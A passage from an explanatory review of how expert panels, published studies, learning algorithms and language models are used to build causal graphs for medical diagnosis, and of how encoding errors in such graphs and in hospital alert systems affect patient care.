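Some relationships run both ways, which a graph without loops cannot show. Damaged lungs fail to clear carbon dioxide, the blood becomes acidic, and the acidity may damage the lungs further. In such cases the modellers noted the loop and drew only one arrow, choosing the influence that came first, acted fastest or was strongest.

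The team also had to decide which uncertain links to include. Nobody knew whether the virus usually reached the deep lung by spreading down from the nose and throat, by infecting it more directly, or through the bloodstream, so the graph includes all three routes. Some patients with dangerously low oxygen did not feel breathless, and one hypothesis was that the virus infects the nervous system and dulls the urge to breathe. The team considered this too speculative and left the arrow out. All of these ideas were unproven, but someone who saw only the diagram would conclude that the experts accepted the three routes and rejected the nervous system hypothesis. The team therefore published a list of disputed points with each graph, along with a dictionary that defines every variable, explains its arrows and cites supporting studies.

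Several parts of the project failed. About 55 experts answered surveys sent before the early workshops, including one with 100 questions, but they often felt that the right answer depended on clinical details the question left out. The team replaced the surveys with background reading. It also put considerable effort into a graph of the immune response, where the experts disagreed most, before shelving it. It stopped most work on a diagnostic graph once accurate COVID-19 tests became available. The team kept two main graphs, one following the infection through the lungs and the other following its complications in other organs.

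The procedure gives good reason to believe that the graphs represent what these experts thought in 2020, but less reason to believe that the experts were right. Mascaro and colleagues list anchoring and deference to status among the known hazards of group work, and a draft prepared in advance could anchor a panel.

The graphs also leave out age, other illnesses and vaccination. The experts judged that these factors change the strength of the arrows but not which arrows exist. That may be true among patients of similar age and health. But across a whole hospital, age can make both heart and kidney complications more likely, so leaving it out makes it a hidden common cause, which misleads learning algorithms. The team expects later users to add such factors.

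The team did so itself when it turned the complications graph into a tool for predicting which patients would deteriorate. It also kept only the organ systems with good data, used one variable each for the lungs, heart and immune system, and dropped late organ failures because the data were hard to extract. The doctors' approval of the original graph did not cover this version, and the team arranged a separate expert review.

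### Scoring links by panel

The COVID-19 team settled most links by discussion. Hill, Joyner and colleagues (2023) instead used a scoring rule in *Assessing Serious Spinal Pathology Using Bayesian Network Decision Support*. They wanted a network to identify the few patients with low back pain who have a dangerous condition, such as cancer, infection, fracture or cauda equina syndrome (compression of the nerves at the base of the spine).

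The panel followed the RAND appropriateness method, in which members score items privately, discuss them, and score them again. Sixteen experts joined, but eight had to leave after missing the deadline for the online part of the second stage. Eight attended the first workshop and seven attended the second. The panel first listed and ranked the variables. Its members then scored each possible link from 0 (no relationship) to 3 (a strong one), and finally estimated probabilities online. A link entered the graph if its median score was high and the scores were close together. The finished network has 38 variables.

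Suppose seven experts score a link 3, 3, 3, 3, 2, 3 and 3. The median is 3 and the spread is small, so the arrow goes in the graph. If they score another link 3, 3, 3, 3, 1, 1 and 0, the median is still 3, but the spread is wide, so the arrow is left out. A missing arrow means no direct influence, even though four of the seven experts are sure that this link is real. Readers can't tell from the graph that the experts disagreed.

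Hill and colleagues then checked the network against published guidance, asked five spinal experts from outside the panel to review it, and tested it on cases with known outcomes. They scored the test by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Condition | Factors in guidance that the network links to it | Reviewers' agreement with the panel (1 is complete) | AUC |
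|---|---|---|---|
| Cauda equina syndrome | 5 of 7 | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| Cancer or other mass | 4 of 6 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Inflammatory condition | 4 of 8 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Fracture | 2 of 10 | 0.34 | 0.70 |
| Infection | 7 of 9 | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| Nerve root condition | 1 of 7 | 0.93 | 0.59 |

The outside reviewers caught the fault only for fracture. The panel had linked fracture to bladder and bowel trouble and numbness around the groin, which are signs of cauda equina syndrome, but not to pain levels or a history of cancer. Recordings of the workshops show that the experts had distinguished fractures caused by injury from those caused by diseased bone, but the graph does not include this distinction.

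The reviewers did not catch the problem with nerve root conditions. The panel had named all seven factors in the guidance early on, but its members were concentrating on dangerous diseases and ranked most of the seven too low to be kept, leaving only muscle weakness. The reviewers agreed almost completely with what was left. They could propose missing variables and links, but reached no consensus on any additional factors.

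Infection is more troubling because its part of the graph passed both other checks but still predicted poorly. The study's conclusion lists nerve root conditions and fracture as the weak points, although infection scored lower than fracture. Hill and colleagues suggest that the signs of spinal infection resemble those of other conditions and that its risk factors are rare. If so, the arrows may be right but of little use for diagnosis.

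All the AUCs are imprecise because the test used only 19 basic cases and altered versions of them, and just one of the 19 was a nerve root condition. Sixteen of the 19 came from the same published framework that supplied the guidance for four of the six conditions. This probably favoured the network, so the low scores are more informative than the high ones.

### Building a graph from published studies

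A panel depends on who turns up and what they remember that day. Ferguson, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *Evidence synthesis for constructing directed acyclic graphs (ESC-DAGs)*, propose starting from the literature instead. Their example is a hypothetical study of whether parents' past drinking affects their teenage children's drinking. The researchers adjust for the teenager's sex and use of other drugs, and find an association. ESC-DAGs handles such a study as follows:

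1. Map the study's conclusion as a graph. An arrow runs from parents' drinking to the teenager's drinking. Adjusting for a variable implies that it is a common cause of both, so sex and drug use each get an arrow to parents' drinking and another to the teenager's drinking. A further link joins sex and drug use, so that every pair is connected.
2. Test every arrow, and then its reverse. Could the cause have come before the effect? Is the relationship plausible? Does any theory support it? Finally, if everyone in the study had one value of the cause, and then everyone had the other, would the outcome differ? An arrow that fails on timing or plausibility goes. A lack of theory is not enough to remove one.
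3. Combine the surviving arrows from all the studies in one graph. New pairs of variables now appear that no single study considered, and these go through the same tests.
4. Merge variables that mean nearly the same thing, especially if they have the same arrows in and out.

In the example, a teenager's drug use cannot have caused the parents' earlier drinking, so reviewers reject that arrow. The reverse arrow is possible, which makes drug use a step on the path from the parents' drinking to the teenager's drinking. The imaginary researchers adjusted for drug use and so removed part of the effect they wanted to measure. Reviewers using ESC-DAGs can therefore correct errors in the studies they draw on. They record each decision in a log, so a clinician can see why an arrow is present and dispute the reason.

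The method's inventors acknowledge that it takes a lot of work and that much of the structure around the main cause and effect rests on theory more than evidence. It also organises the search around one cause and one outcome, so a diagnostic network with dozens of diseases would need many such reviews. Nobody could use it to map a disease as new as COVID-19 was in early 2020.

ESC-DAGs starts with every pair of variables joined and removes arrows, whereas the COVID-19 workshops mostly added arrows to a draft. Two groups with the same beliefs can therefore produce different graphs, because a link that nobody discusses is left out when arrows are added but stays in when they are removed. Removal is safer in this respect, since omitting an arrow is a stronger claim than including one. But it is slow, because a network of 38 variables has 703 pairs to consider. Each unnecessary arrow from a yes-or-no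 variable also doubles the size of a probability table.

### What published graphs leave out

Most causal graphs in health research get much less care than any of these. *Use of directed acyclic graphs (DAGs) to identify confounders* (Tennant, Murray and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 234 articles published between 1999 and 2017 that used them. Researchers mostly drew the graphs to decide which variables to adjust for, not to diagnose patients. Only 144 of the articles made a graph available. The typical graph had 12 variables and included 46% of all possible arrows, which means it ruled out a direct effect between more than half of the pairs. Only 8 of the 144 articles cited a source for at least one arrow, and 37% included an unobserved variable. None of the articles reported testing the graph against the study's data.

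A low percentage can be correct, since many variables have no direct effect on each other, but it is worrying that so few authors gave reasons. Tennant and colleagues recommend assuming an arrow exists unless theory or evidence justifies leaving it out.

The review also provides unplanned evidence that these diagrams are easy to misread. On first reading, the reviewers miscounted the variables or arrows in 39% of the graphs. Mistakes were more common in larger graphs and somewhat less common where the arrows all ran from left to right or top to bottom. If researchers who study causal graphs make these mistakes, a busy clinician is likely to overlook some arrows in a large graph.

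Practice has not improved much, even in leading journals. Deng and Du (2026), in *Construction and Application of Directed Acyclic Graphs in Leading Medical Journals*, examined 72 graphs from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, *The Lancet*, *JAMA* and *The BMJ*. The articles gave no basis for the arrows in 70% of the graphs and mentioned expert involvement for only 15%. In 54% of cases, the researchers adjusted for different variables from those their own graph called for, sometimes because data were missing. Poor reporting doesn't prove that the arrows are wrong, but a hospital that borrows links from published graphs will often be unable to check what they are based on.

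### When different groups draw the same graph

If expert knowledge is reliable, two groups given the same question should draw similar graphs. In *Reflection on modern methods*, Rodrigues, Kreif and colleagues (2022) compared stakeholders' knowledge with the literature on the effects of online consultations in English general practice. Twenty people (patients, health professionals, researchers, health service managers and industry representatives) met for two and a half hours and split into three groups. The research team separately drew graphs from the literature, guided by ESC-DAGs.

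For one outcome, the use of hospital services, the two sources together named 15 common causes. Seven appeared in both graphs, six only in the research team's literature graph, and two only in the workshop's. The two from the workshop were the patient's level of English and skill with digital devices, which plausibly influence who consults a doctor online. The workshop missed the patient's reason for making contact, which is at least as obvious an influence.

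In *Building causal models in pain research*, De Paepe, Gibby and colleagues (2025) used three sources to build a graph for studying whether poor executive functioning (roughly, the ability to hold attention and switch between tasks) keeps people in severe chronic pain. Eight researchers drew a graph, seven people with chronic pain suggested 60 factors, and five earlier studies supplied the variables they had adjusted for, between one and eight each. The combined graph has 18 common causes, including medication side effects and trauma later in life, which both came from the people with chronic pain.

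Both studies show that one source is likely to miss common causes that another finds. We can't tell from them how far two similar panels of doctors would agree, because the groups differed in background, time and instructions. The researchers also made the final decisions about the graphs in both studies. In the first, they completed the workshop's graph themselves when time ran out, and few participants replied when asked to check it.

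*Causal Discovery Should Embrace the Wisdom of the Crowd* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring individual disagreement. Twenty people recruited online read a description of each variable in Asia, the eight-variable network about breathlessness, and then judged pairs of variables. Some participants were confident about almost every pair, while others' confidence varied widely from one pair to the next. Participants largely agreed on some pairs and very little on others. They were not necessarily doctors, so a panel of chest physicians might agree more. Even so, the variation is a reason not to give each expert a single reliability score, because the same person can be well informed about one link and guessing about the next.

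### Pooling disagreement or keeping it

The simplest way to combine graphs is to keep everything. Rodrigues and colleagues put all 15 common causes in their final graph. De Paepe and colleagues were more selective about variables but kept arrows they were unsure about. Keeping more is usually the cautious choice when estimating one effect, although a wrongly included variable can introduce bias.

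Majority voting keeps the graph smaller but can produce something that no expert believes. Imagine three clinicians who each draw two arrows between poor sleep, pain and low mood:

- The first draws poor sleep → pain → low mood.
- The second draws pain → low mood → poor sleep.
- The third draws low mood → poor sleep → pain.

None of these graphs contains a loop, but each of the three arrows has two votes out of three, and together they form a loop. One remedy is to add arrows in order of support and skip any that would close a loop. Here all three have equal support, so the choice of which to skip would be arbitrary. Another remedy is to give each variable a separate copy for each day or week, so that tonight's sleep affects tomorrow's pain. The COVID-19 team did this for its prediction tool.

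Lin and colleagues describe two more elaborate ways to pool opinions. The first builds a graph for each expert and then combines the graphs, giving more weight to experts who seem reliable. The second pools the answers to each question, estimating how hard the question is and how well each expert handles questions of that kind. This makes better use of a lung specialist who answers only questions about the lungs but answers them very well. However, it needs more answers because it has more quantities to estimate. Lin and colleagues also see advantages in asking fallible experts about causal order instead of direct arrows.

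Pooling always discards something and is sometimes unnecessary. Shrier and Platt (2008), in *Reducing bias through directed acyclic graphs*, advise researchers who cannot choose between graphs to draw each one and check whether the same adjustments work for all of them. If so, the dispute does not affect the analysis. Otherwise, the researchers should report each interpretation. De Paepe and colleagues planned something similar for health habits such as exercise and smoking, which might be a cause or a result of poor executive functioning. They drew the habits as a result and proposed to repeat the analysis with the habits as a common cause.

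Estimates from competing graphs can also be averaged for diagnosis. In the pneumonia example, a patient with a high CRP and a fever had a 57% probability of pneumonia if no arrow joined those two findings, and 37% if one did. Suppose clinicians disagree about the arrow and put 60% of their confidence in the graph without it. The weighted estimate is 0.6 × 57 + 0.4 × 37, or 49%. If doctors give antibiotics when the probability is above 20%, both graphs lead to the same treatment, so clinicians don't need to resolve the disagreement for this patient. If the threshold is 50%, the graphs lead to opposite decisions, and a doctor who saw only the 49% estimate wouldn't know that.

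Two experts may also disagree because they see different patients. *Incorporating Expert Knowledge into Bayesian Causal Discovery* (Björkman, Loría and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm that sorts records into groups and learns a separate graph for each. An expert gives a probability for selected links. A probability of 0 forbids the link, 1 requires it, and values in between influence the search without settling whether the link is included. In tests with simulated data and a simulated expert, the advice improved the learned graphs. The method addresses differences between patients, but it does not preserve conflicting opinions from several doctors about the same patients.

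### Language models as a source of links

Expert time is scarce, and a language model can answer questions about hundreds of links in minutes. *Using GPT-4 to guide causal machine learning* (Constantinou, Kitson and Zanga, 2024) tested GPT-4 Turbo, now several generations old, on five networks. Three concerned health: childhood diarrhoea in India, the COVID-19 pandemic in the UK, and violence among released prisoners with mental illness. The researchers gave GPT-4 only the names of the variables, asked for causal links in ten wordings, and kept the links that appeared in at least two thirds of the answers.

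People who weren't told where each graph came from then rated GPT-4's graphs the most accurate, with the experts' graphs close behind and those learned from data far behind. When the researchers used GPT-4's links to constrain learning algorithms, the algorithms produced graphs closer to the experts'.

These ratings measure how sensible a graph looks. If an algorithm's graph shows rainbows causing rain, it will be rated below almost any graph that fits common sense, even if its other arrows are better. The raters also answered 93% of the questions about the smallest network, which was about football, but only 45% of those about the largest, which had 56 variables.

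A more serious problem is that the experts' graphs had already been published. GPT-4's training text may have included them, or the articles behind them, and withholding the data does not prevent that. Constantinou and colleagues note that it is unresolved whether language models reason about causes or rearrange what they have memorised, and they cite earlier studies on both sides. In one study, on diagnosing nerve pain, ChatGPT was good at naming true causal links but often left links out.

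The COVID-19 panel's job was to interpret the literature, so repeating it is not a fault in itself, but there is a risk of counting one source twice. If a clinician and a language model both take a link from the same review article, their agreement adds no independent evidence for that link. Querying the same model ten times doesn't solve this, because it averages out the effects of wording but doesn't correct any error the model has learned.

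The difficulty remains with newer models, because the tests of GPT-5 nano and Claude Opus 4.1 described earlier also used well-known benchmarks. GPT-5 nano's poor result on Alarm, a network published in 1989, shows that publication doesn't guarantee that a model will reproduce a graph, but a high score on such a network would still be hard to interpret. Lin and colleagues recommend treating language models as imperfect experts who supplement human ones, and checking their answers for consistency and agreement between different models.

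Comparing a language model with physicians would be most informative on a question for which no graph has been published. One panel of doctors could draw a graph and keep it private, while a second panel and the model answered the same questions about its links. Without the second panel, nobody could tell whether the model's differences from the graph were errors or ordinary disagreement between doctors.

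## Encoding errors and the harm they do

An encoding error is a mistake in turning medical knowledge or patient records into the variables, links, states or probabilities of a causal graph. Panels of doctors, learning algorithms and language models can all make these errors. The table gives a medical example of each of seven kinds.

| Error | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Omitted variable | A chest-pain network has no variable for a blood clot in the lung | It divides the probability among the diseases it does include |
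| Missing link | Two blood tests both reflect inflammation, but no arrow joins them | It counts the same evidence twice |
| Reversed link | An arrow runs from oxygen treatment to low blood oxygen | Withholding oxygen appears to help |
| Badly defined state | "No raised troponin" (a marker of heart damage) covers both a normal result and a test nobody ordered | An untested patient looks as safe as one with a normal result |
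| Wrong probability | The table gives fever in 100% of pneumonia patients | A patient without a fever cannot have pneumonia |
| Outdated belief | Suppressing extra heartbeats after a heart attack prevents sudden death | The network recommends a harmful drug |
| Proxy | Race stands in for muscle mass in an estimate of kidney function | The estimate is wrong for anyone unlike the group average |

These kinds of error overlap, since an outdated belief enters a graph as a wrong link or a wrong number. They are still worth separating because some do far more damage than others and some are much harder to spot.

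### Counting one finding twice

Suppose a pneumonia network includes two blood tests for inflammation, CRP and the erythrocyte sedimentation rate (ESR). As before, 10% of patients have pneumonia, and a high result on either test is four times as common with pneumonia as without it. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that both tests are always high in the same patients, so the second adds no information.

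| Evidence | Odds of pneumonia | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| High CRP | 4 to 9 | 31% |
| High CRP and ESR, with a link between them | 4 to 9 | 31% |
| High CRP and ESR, with no link | 16 to 9 | 64% |

If a graph omits the link between two tests that duplicate each other, it counts the same evidence twice. Suppose a patient has a 10% risk of bacterial infection and both tests are positive, each with a likelihood ratio of 4. The correct risk is 31%, but the graph gives 64%. A doctor who treats above 50% would prescribe antibiotics because of a test that added no information. Real tests overlap only partly, so the correct risk is usually between these two figures. But exact duplicates do occur in hospital records, where a nurse's temperature reading, the word "febrile" in a doctor's note and a billing code for fever can all describe the same event. Counting a finding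 with the same likelihood ratio three times would give 88%.

Counting a normal result twice is falsely reassuring. One low CRP reduces the probability of pneumonia to 2.7%, but counting it twice reduces it to 0.7%.

AUC, a common measure of performance, can also fail to reveal this error. Among 1,000 patients, the faulty network assigns a 64% probability of pneumonia to the 260 with high results and 0.7% to the other 740, so it predicts about 171 cases when there are only 100. Yet it ranks the patients in the same order as the correct network, so the two networks have the same AUC.

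### Adding noise to the probabilities

Researchers measure the harm from wrong probabilities by adding random errors to a working network's tables and seeing how much worse its diagnoses become. Pradhan, Henrion and colleagues (1996) did this with networks for liver and bile diseases in *The sensitivity of belief networks to imprecise probabilities*. Henrion, Pradhan and colleagues (2013) describe the experiment and try to explain its result in *Why is diagnosis using belief networks insensitive to imprecision in probabilities?*, first presented in 1996.

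They used three networks with 42, 146 and 245 variables, and simulated patients generated from the larger network that contained all three. They changed each probability p as follows:

new log-odds = log₁₀(p / (1 − p)) + e

The error e is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. When σ is 1, a typical error multiplies or divides the odds by 10. The team made ten noisy copies of each network for each combination of noise level and probability type, and scored the copies by the average probability they assigned to the truth.

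Without noise, the networks assigned an average probability of 73% to diseases that were present and 97% to the absence of diseases that were not present. Noise lowered these averages, but surprisingly little given how large it was.

In *Sensitivity of Bayesian Networks to Noise in Their Parameters*, Onisko and Druzdzel (2024) ran a stricter test, counting how often the most probable diagnosis from each of eight networks was correct for real patients. Their largest network, Hepar II, covers 11 liver diseases. Experts supplied its links in about 50 hours of interviews, and its probabilities came from the records of 699 patients. The other seven networks were learned from public datasets.

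| σ | A typical error turns 80% into | Simulated patients (1996) | Real patients (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 72% or 86% | Not tested | Almost no loss |
| 0.5 | 56% or 93% | Not tested | Accuracy falls |
| 1 | 29% or 98% | Modest loss | Falls further |
| 2 | 4% or 99.8% | Modest loss | Falls further |
| 3 | 0.4% or 99.98% | Sharp loss from some types of error | Not tested |

The 2024 tests went up in steps of 0.5, so the safe limit of about 0.2 is based mainly on earlier work in which the same researchers tested Hepar II in steps of 0.1. This limit is hard for a human expert to meet, since it requires an estimate between 72% and 86% when the true probability is 80%.

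The two studies differ partly because they measured different things. When Onisko and Druzdzel repeated the 1996 experiment on Hepar II, the average probability of the true disease rose with noise, probably because random errors tend to raise the probabilities of rare diseases. But the noise also changed which disease ranked first in individual patients, and the average hid these errors, which would matter to a doctor. Kipersztok and Wang (2001), in *Another look at sensitivity of Bayesian networks to imprecise probabilities*, also found some networks more sensitive than people had believed, though their networks diagnosed faults in aircraft.

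### Why some errors cancel and others do not

Henrion and colleagues explain part of the tolerance for noise with an example in which 70% of a group of patients have a disease. One system gives every patient a 70% probability of disease. A second, noisier system gives a random half of them 100% and the other half 40%. On average, both systems assign a probability of 58% to the correct diagnosis, so by that measure the noise did no harm. But a doctor who treats patients with a probability above 50% would treat everyone with the first system and only half of them with the second, even though the disease is equally common in the untreated half.

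Strong evidence also makes a diagnosis less sensitive to encoding errors. If the odds of a disease are 1,000 to 1, a tenfold error in those odds reduces its probability only from 99.9% to 99%. If the probability is 31%, the same error could give anything from 4% to 82%. Errors therefore change the result most in uncertain cases, where a doctor most needs help.

The type of probability matters too. The liver networks used the noisy-OR rule, under which each finding has a link probability (the chance that the disease produces it) and a leak probability (the chance that it appears without any listed disease). A positive finding then has this likelihood ratio:

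(leak + link × (1 − leak)) / leak

If a disease causes a finding 80% of the time (the link) and the finding occurs without the disease 5% of the time (the leak), the finding is about 16 times as likely in patients with the disease as in those without it. A tenfold error in the odds of the link changes this ratio to 6 or 20. Noise in the links made the networks miss diseases because such errors can greatly weaken a finding as evidence but strengthen it only slightly. A tenfold error in the odds of the leak changes the ratio to 2.5 or 153. Noise in the leaks produced false diagnoses because a ratio as high as 153 makes a common finding look like near-proof of the disease. Experts asked how often a disease causes a symptom should therefore also estimate how often the symptom occurs without it, which is harder for specialists who mostly see sick people.

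Onisko and Druzdzel also tested biased errors. Overconfident errors, which push probabilities towards 0% and 100%, did the least damage in all eight networks, and underconfident errors did the most. This is fairly reassuring because experts tend to be overconfident, but they measured only whether the top diagnosis was right. A network can name the correct disease and still badly overstate its certainty, as in the double-counting example.

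A false zero is the exception to this tolerance of overconfidence. A network multiplies probabilities, so once one is zero, no other evidence can raise the result. If its table gives fever in 100% of pneumonia cases, the network will calculate no chance of pneumonia for a patient without a fever, even when the X-ray shows an infected lung. Onisko and Druzdzel, in *Impact of Quality of Bayesian Network Parameters on Accuracy*, created false zeros by rounding the 2,139 probabilities in Hepar II, then replaced the zeros with a tiny value such as 0.001.

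| Probabilities rounded to steps of | Zeros in the tables | Correct diagnoses | Correct after replacing zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 116 | 59.5% | 59.5% |
| 0.1 | 400 | 29.5% | 58.2% |
| 0.2 | 605 | 21.9% | 57.5% |
| 0.5 | 1,056 | 10.0% | 51.5% |
| 1 | 1,453 | 16.1% | 47.9% |

Rounding the network's probabilities to the nearest tenth halved its accuracy, and almost all of the loss came from small probabilities that were rounded to zero. When the zeros were replaced with nonzero values, even a network whose only probabilities were "almost never" and "almost always" was right nearly half the time, compared with about 60% for the original.

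Learned tables can contain false zeros even without rounding. *Structural Refinement of Bayesian Networks for Efficient Model Parameterisation* (Drury, Barons and Smith, 2025) explains that the simplest method divides the number of patients with a finding by the number in that row of the table. If the true rate is 5% and the row has 20 patients, there is a 36% chance that none of them has the finding, and the entry will be zero. Small rows are common. A finding with six yes-or-no parents has 64 rows, so a dataset of 1,000 patients has an average of 16 per row. Some learning methods prevent false zeros by adding a few imaginary patients to every row.

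### Removing variables and reversing arrows

Errors in the graph itself can be more serious. In *Sensitivity of Bayesian Networks to Errors in Their Structure*, Onisko and Druzdzel (2024) started with eight networks learned from medical datasets and treated them as correct. They then removed variables and removed or reversed links, one at a time, and measured the AUC for the most common diagnosis after each change.

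Most of the networks lost little accuracy with up to 10% of their variables missing, 20% of their links missing, or 70% of their arrows reversed. Removing the most informative variables first did much more harm than removing variables at random or starting with the least informative. One network that classifies recordings of a baby's heartbeat before birth had an AUC of 0.945 for recognising normal recordings. Removing the most informative 20% of its variables reduced this to 0.833, and removing 40% reduced it to 0.637, not far above guessing. Two other networks also deteriorated as soon as the first of their most informative variables were removed.

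Accuracy, a simpler measure, would have hidden much of this damage. In the breast cancer dataset, 70.3% of patients have the same outcome, so a network that always predicts that outcome is right 70.3% of the time without using any findings. When Onisko and Druzdzel removed variables from the breast cancer network, its accuracy stayed constant.

The high tolerance for reversed arrows fits the earlier pneumonia example, where the arrow's direction mattered for treatment but not for diagnosis. Onisko and Druzdzel also recalculated the probability tables from patient data after every change, which partly offset the damage to each network. This correction doesn't occur in a hand-built network whose probabilities come from an expert.

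Another reason their result for missing links is probably too reassuring is that AUC can miss double counting entirely, as it did with CRP and ESR. Recalculating the tables doesn't remove the double counting either, because each test's table was already correct.

Some simplifications are safe. Pradhan and colleagues reduced four levels of severity (absent, mild, moderate and severe) to present or absent, and found no significant effect on diagnosis. They also tested the network on patients with diseases it did not include, and average performance fell modestly. That average understates the harm to a patient with a missing disease, because the network can't name that disease.

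Together, the experiments support spending experts' time first on the list of variables, then on the links, then on the probabilities that are close to zero or affect a decision. Henrion and colleagues reached a similar view, though their evidence came from simulated patients and networks built almost entirely with noisy-OR.

### Errors in working hospital systems

Hospitals have used simpler decision support for decades, mostly alerts that follow if-then rules. Like the builders of causal graphs, the people who write these rules have to turn medical knowledge into variables and states, and their failures are much better documented.

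*Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (Wright, Hickman and colleagues, 2016) describes four failures at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. One alert reminded doctors to check thyroid function once a year in patients taking amiodarone, a heart-rhythm drug that can damage the thyroid. In November 2009 the drug's internal code changed from 40 to 7099, but nobody updated the alert's rule. Patients already on the drug kept the old code, so their alerts continued, and the total declined only slowly as new patients replaced them. The fault lasted until February 2013, when one of the researchers happened to demonstrate the alert and it did not appear. The researchers estimated that the system had missed 9,774 alerts.

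The researchers then plotted the daily counts for all 201 active alerts. A reminder to test two-year-olds for lead had stopped appearing for 850 days, and an estimated 176,708 alerts were missed. Someone had added conditions about sex and smoking to the rule, apparently by accident and without specifying any values, so no child could meet them. The same alert can appear many times for one patient, so the number of children affected was much smaller.

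The other two faults produced too many alerts. In one, after a software upgrade, the system recommended mammograms and cervical smears for a healthy two-month-old boy. In the other, a drug classification service began reporting that no drug prevented blood clots, and over 19 days doctors received about 70,000 unnecessary suggestions to start aspirin or a similar drug, many for patients who already took one.

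Such failures are common. Of 29 chief medical information officers who answered a survey by Wright and colleagues, 27 had seen at least one, although people with a story to tell may have been more likely to reply. Wright, Ai and colleagues, in *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions*, later collected 68 cases from 14 sites in the United States. The three most frequent causes correspond closely to errors in a graph:

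- In 14 cases the design was right but somebody built it wrongly. An alert meant for inhaled fluticasone, a steroid, also appeared for patients using it as a nasal spray.
- In 11 cases the design itself was wrong. An expert who wanted a rule to cover all heparins, a family of blood thinners, listed only one type.
- In 10 cases a new code or term appeared and nobody updated the rule, as with amiodarone.

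Most of these errors are badly defined states. A doctor who approved "patient is taking heparin" would have had no reason to object, because the mistake was in the list of codes behind the phrase. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes nine more cases in which rules misjudged how a drug enters the body. Reviewers of a causal graph therefore need to see the exact codes, units and time limits behind each variable as well as its name.

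These studies counted alerts, and Wright and colleagues lacked the information to classify the 68 cases by patient harm. *Where Does Responsibility Lie?* (2022), a legal analysis, notes that some serious lapses linked to decision support have harmed patients. The total harm is unknown, partly because a missing reminder leaves little evidence.

### When the medical belief was wrong

A builder can encode a belief perfectly and still cause harm if the belief is false. In the 1980s, cardiologists knew that extra beats from the heart's lower chambers after a heart attack predicted sudden death. They also had drugs that suppressed those beats. Many concluded that the drugs would save lives, and prescribed them. As a causal graph, the reasoning runs:

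drug → fewer extra beats → fewer sudden deaths

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this belief only in patients whose extra beats had already responded to treatment. Its 1991 report covered 1,498 patients assigned to encainide, flecainide or a matching placebo and followed for an average of ten months. Of the 755 patients on a drug, 63 died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%).

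The first arrow was correct, since the drugs did suppress the beats. The second was drawn because doctors had mistaken a good predictor of death for a cause, or at least for a cause that mattered enough to treat. The graph was also missing an arrow from the drugs directly to death, since the drugs can trigger fatal heart rhythms. A panel of heart specialists would probably have approved the graph. Hospital records might not have corrected the errors either, because doctors gave the drugs to patients they already considered at risk.

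The race term in kidney equations came from data as well as belief. Laboratories use the blood level of creatinine, a waste product of muscle, to estimate how well the kidneys filter blood. In the studies behind the equations, Black participants had higher creatinine on average than others with the same measured kidney function. Researchers attributed this difference to greater muscle mass. A widely used equation from 2009 therefore multiplied the estimate by 1.159 if the patient was Black.

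Race was a proxy for something nobody had measured, and the multiplier applied to every Black patient regardless of build. The multiplier could also change treatment. In the United States, adults can start building up waiting time for a kidney transplant when their estimated kidney function is 20 or below (in millilitres per minute, adjusted for body size). The multiplier raised an estimate of 18 to 21, so a Black patient could not yet start building up waiting time, while a non-Black patient with the same age, sex and creatinine could.

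In 2021 a task force of the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology recommended a new equation that did not include race. In 2023 the national transplant network began requiring hospitals to correct the waiting times of Black patients whom the old equation had delayed.

The new equation, which leaves out the proxy, still makes errors. The old equation's median estimate was 3.7 units too high for Black patients and 0.5 too high for others. The new equation's is 3.6 too low for Black patients and 3.9 too high for others. The new equation spreads the error more evenly and no longer delays Black patients' care, but it is less accurate for everyone else. Adding a second blood marker, cystatin C, which depends less on muscle, gives better estimates without using race. A clinician who finds a proxy in a graph should therefore ask what it stands for and whether the hospital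 can measure that directly.

### Which errors people notice

An expert's mistake is at least visible in the graph. Anyone can see an arrow from extra heartbeats to sudden death, ask for the evidence, and propose a trial. But reviewers usually have the same medical training as the expert and may overlook the same things, as the outside specialists did with nerve root conditions in the spinal network.

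Mistakes in records enter a learned graph without anyone stating them. If an algorithm had learned from the Boston hospital's records from after 2009, with "takes amiodarone" defined by the old code, it would have counted every new user of the drug as a non-user, and the link between amiodarone and thyroid disease would have weakened or disappeared. A clinician might notice that such a well-known link was missing, but would be less likely to notice the loss of an obscure one.

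Errors in the diagnoses themselves are even harder to find. In the first pneumonia example, 100 of the 1,000 patients have the disease, and 75 of those 100 have a fever. If doctors recognise every case with a fever but only 10 of the 25 without one, the records will contain 85 cases, 88% of them with a fever, and will list the 15 missed patients as free of pneumonia.

| Patients without a fever | Number | With pneumonia | Probability |
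|---|---|---|---|
| In reality | 700 | 25 | 3.6% |
| In the records | 700 | 10 | 1.4% |

A network trained on these records would understate the risk by more than half for the patients whom doctors already miss. If the hospital tested it on more of its own records, the 1.4% would look accurate. A doctor reviewing the table would probably find 88% about right too, because it matches the cases that doctors have recognised. So the hand-built and learned graphs could agree and both be wrong.

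Whether an error adds an alert or suppresses one also affects who notices it. Users reported 37 of the 68 malfunctions that Wright and colleagues collected, and were much more likely to report an alert that should not have appeared than one that failed to appear. The collection contains 33 malfunctions that produced unwarranted alerts and 18 that suppressed needed ones, so the true share of missing alerts is probably higher. A diagnostic network has the same weakness, because a doctor can challenge a strange suggestion but may never learn that the network gave the right disease too low a probability.

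## Prediction tests on the same patients

Experts and algorithms make different mistakes, so one way to compare their graphs is to test which predicts better on the same patients. Two such comparisons, one on lung cancer patients and one on psychiatric patients, gave opposite results. Much of the conflict comes from how the researchers ran the tests.

### Lung cancer: the clinicians' graph came last

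*Bayesian Networks for Clinical Decision Support in Lung Cancer Care* (Sesen, Nicholson and colleagues, 2013) used records from England's national lung cancer audit, keeping 117,426 patients and 13 variables. Eleven variables describe the patient before treatment, including age, tumour stage, lung capacity and performance status (a score for general physical well-being). The other two are the treatment and whether the patient was alive a year later, as 33% were.

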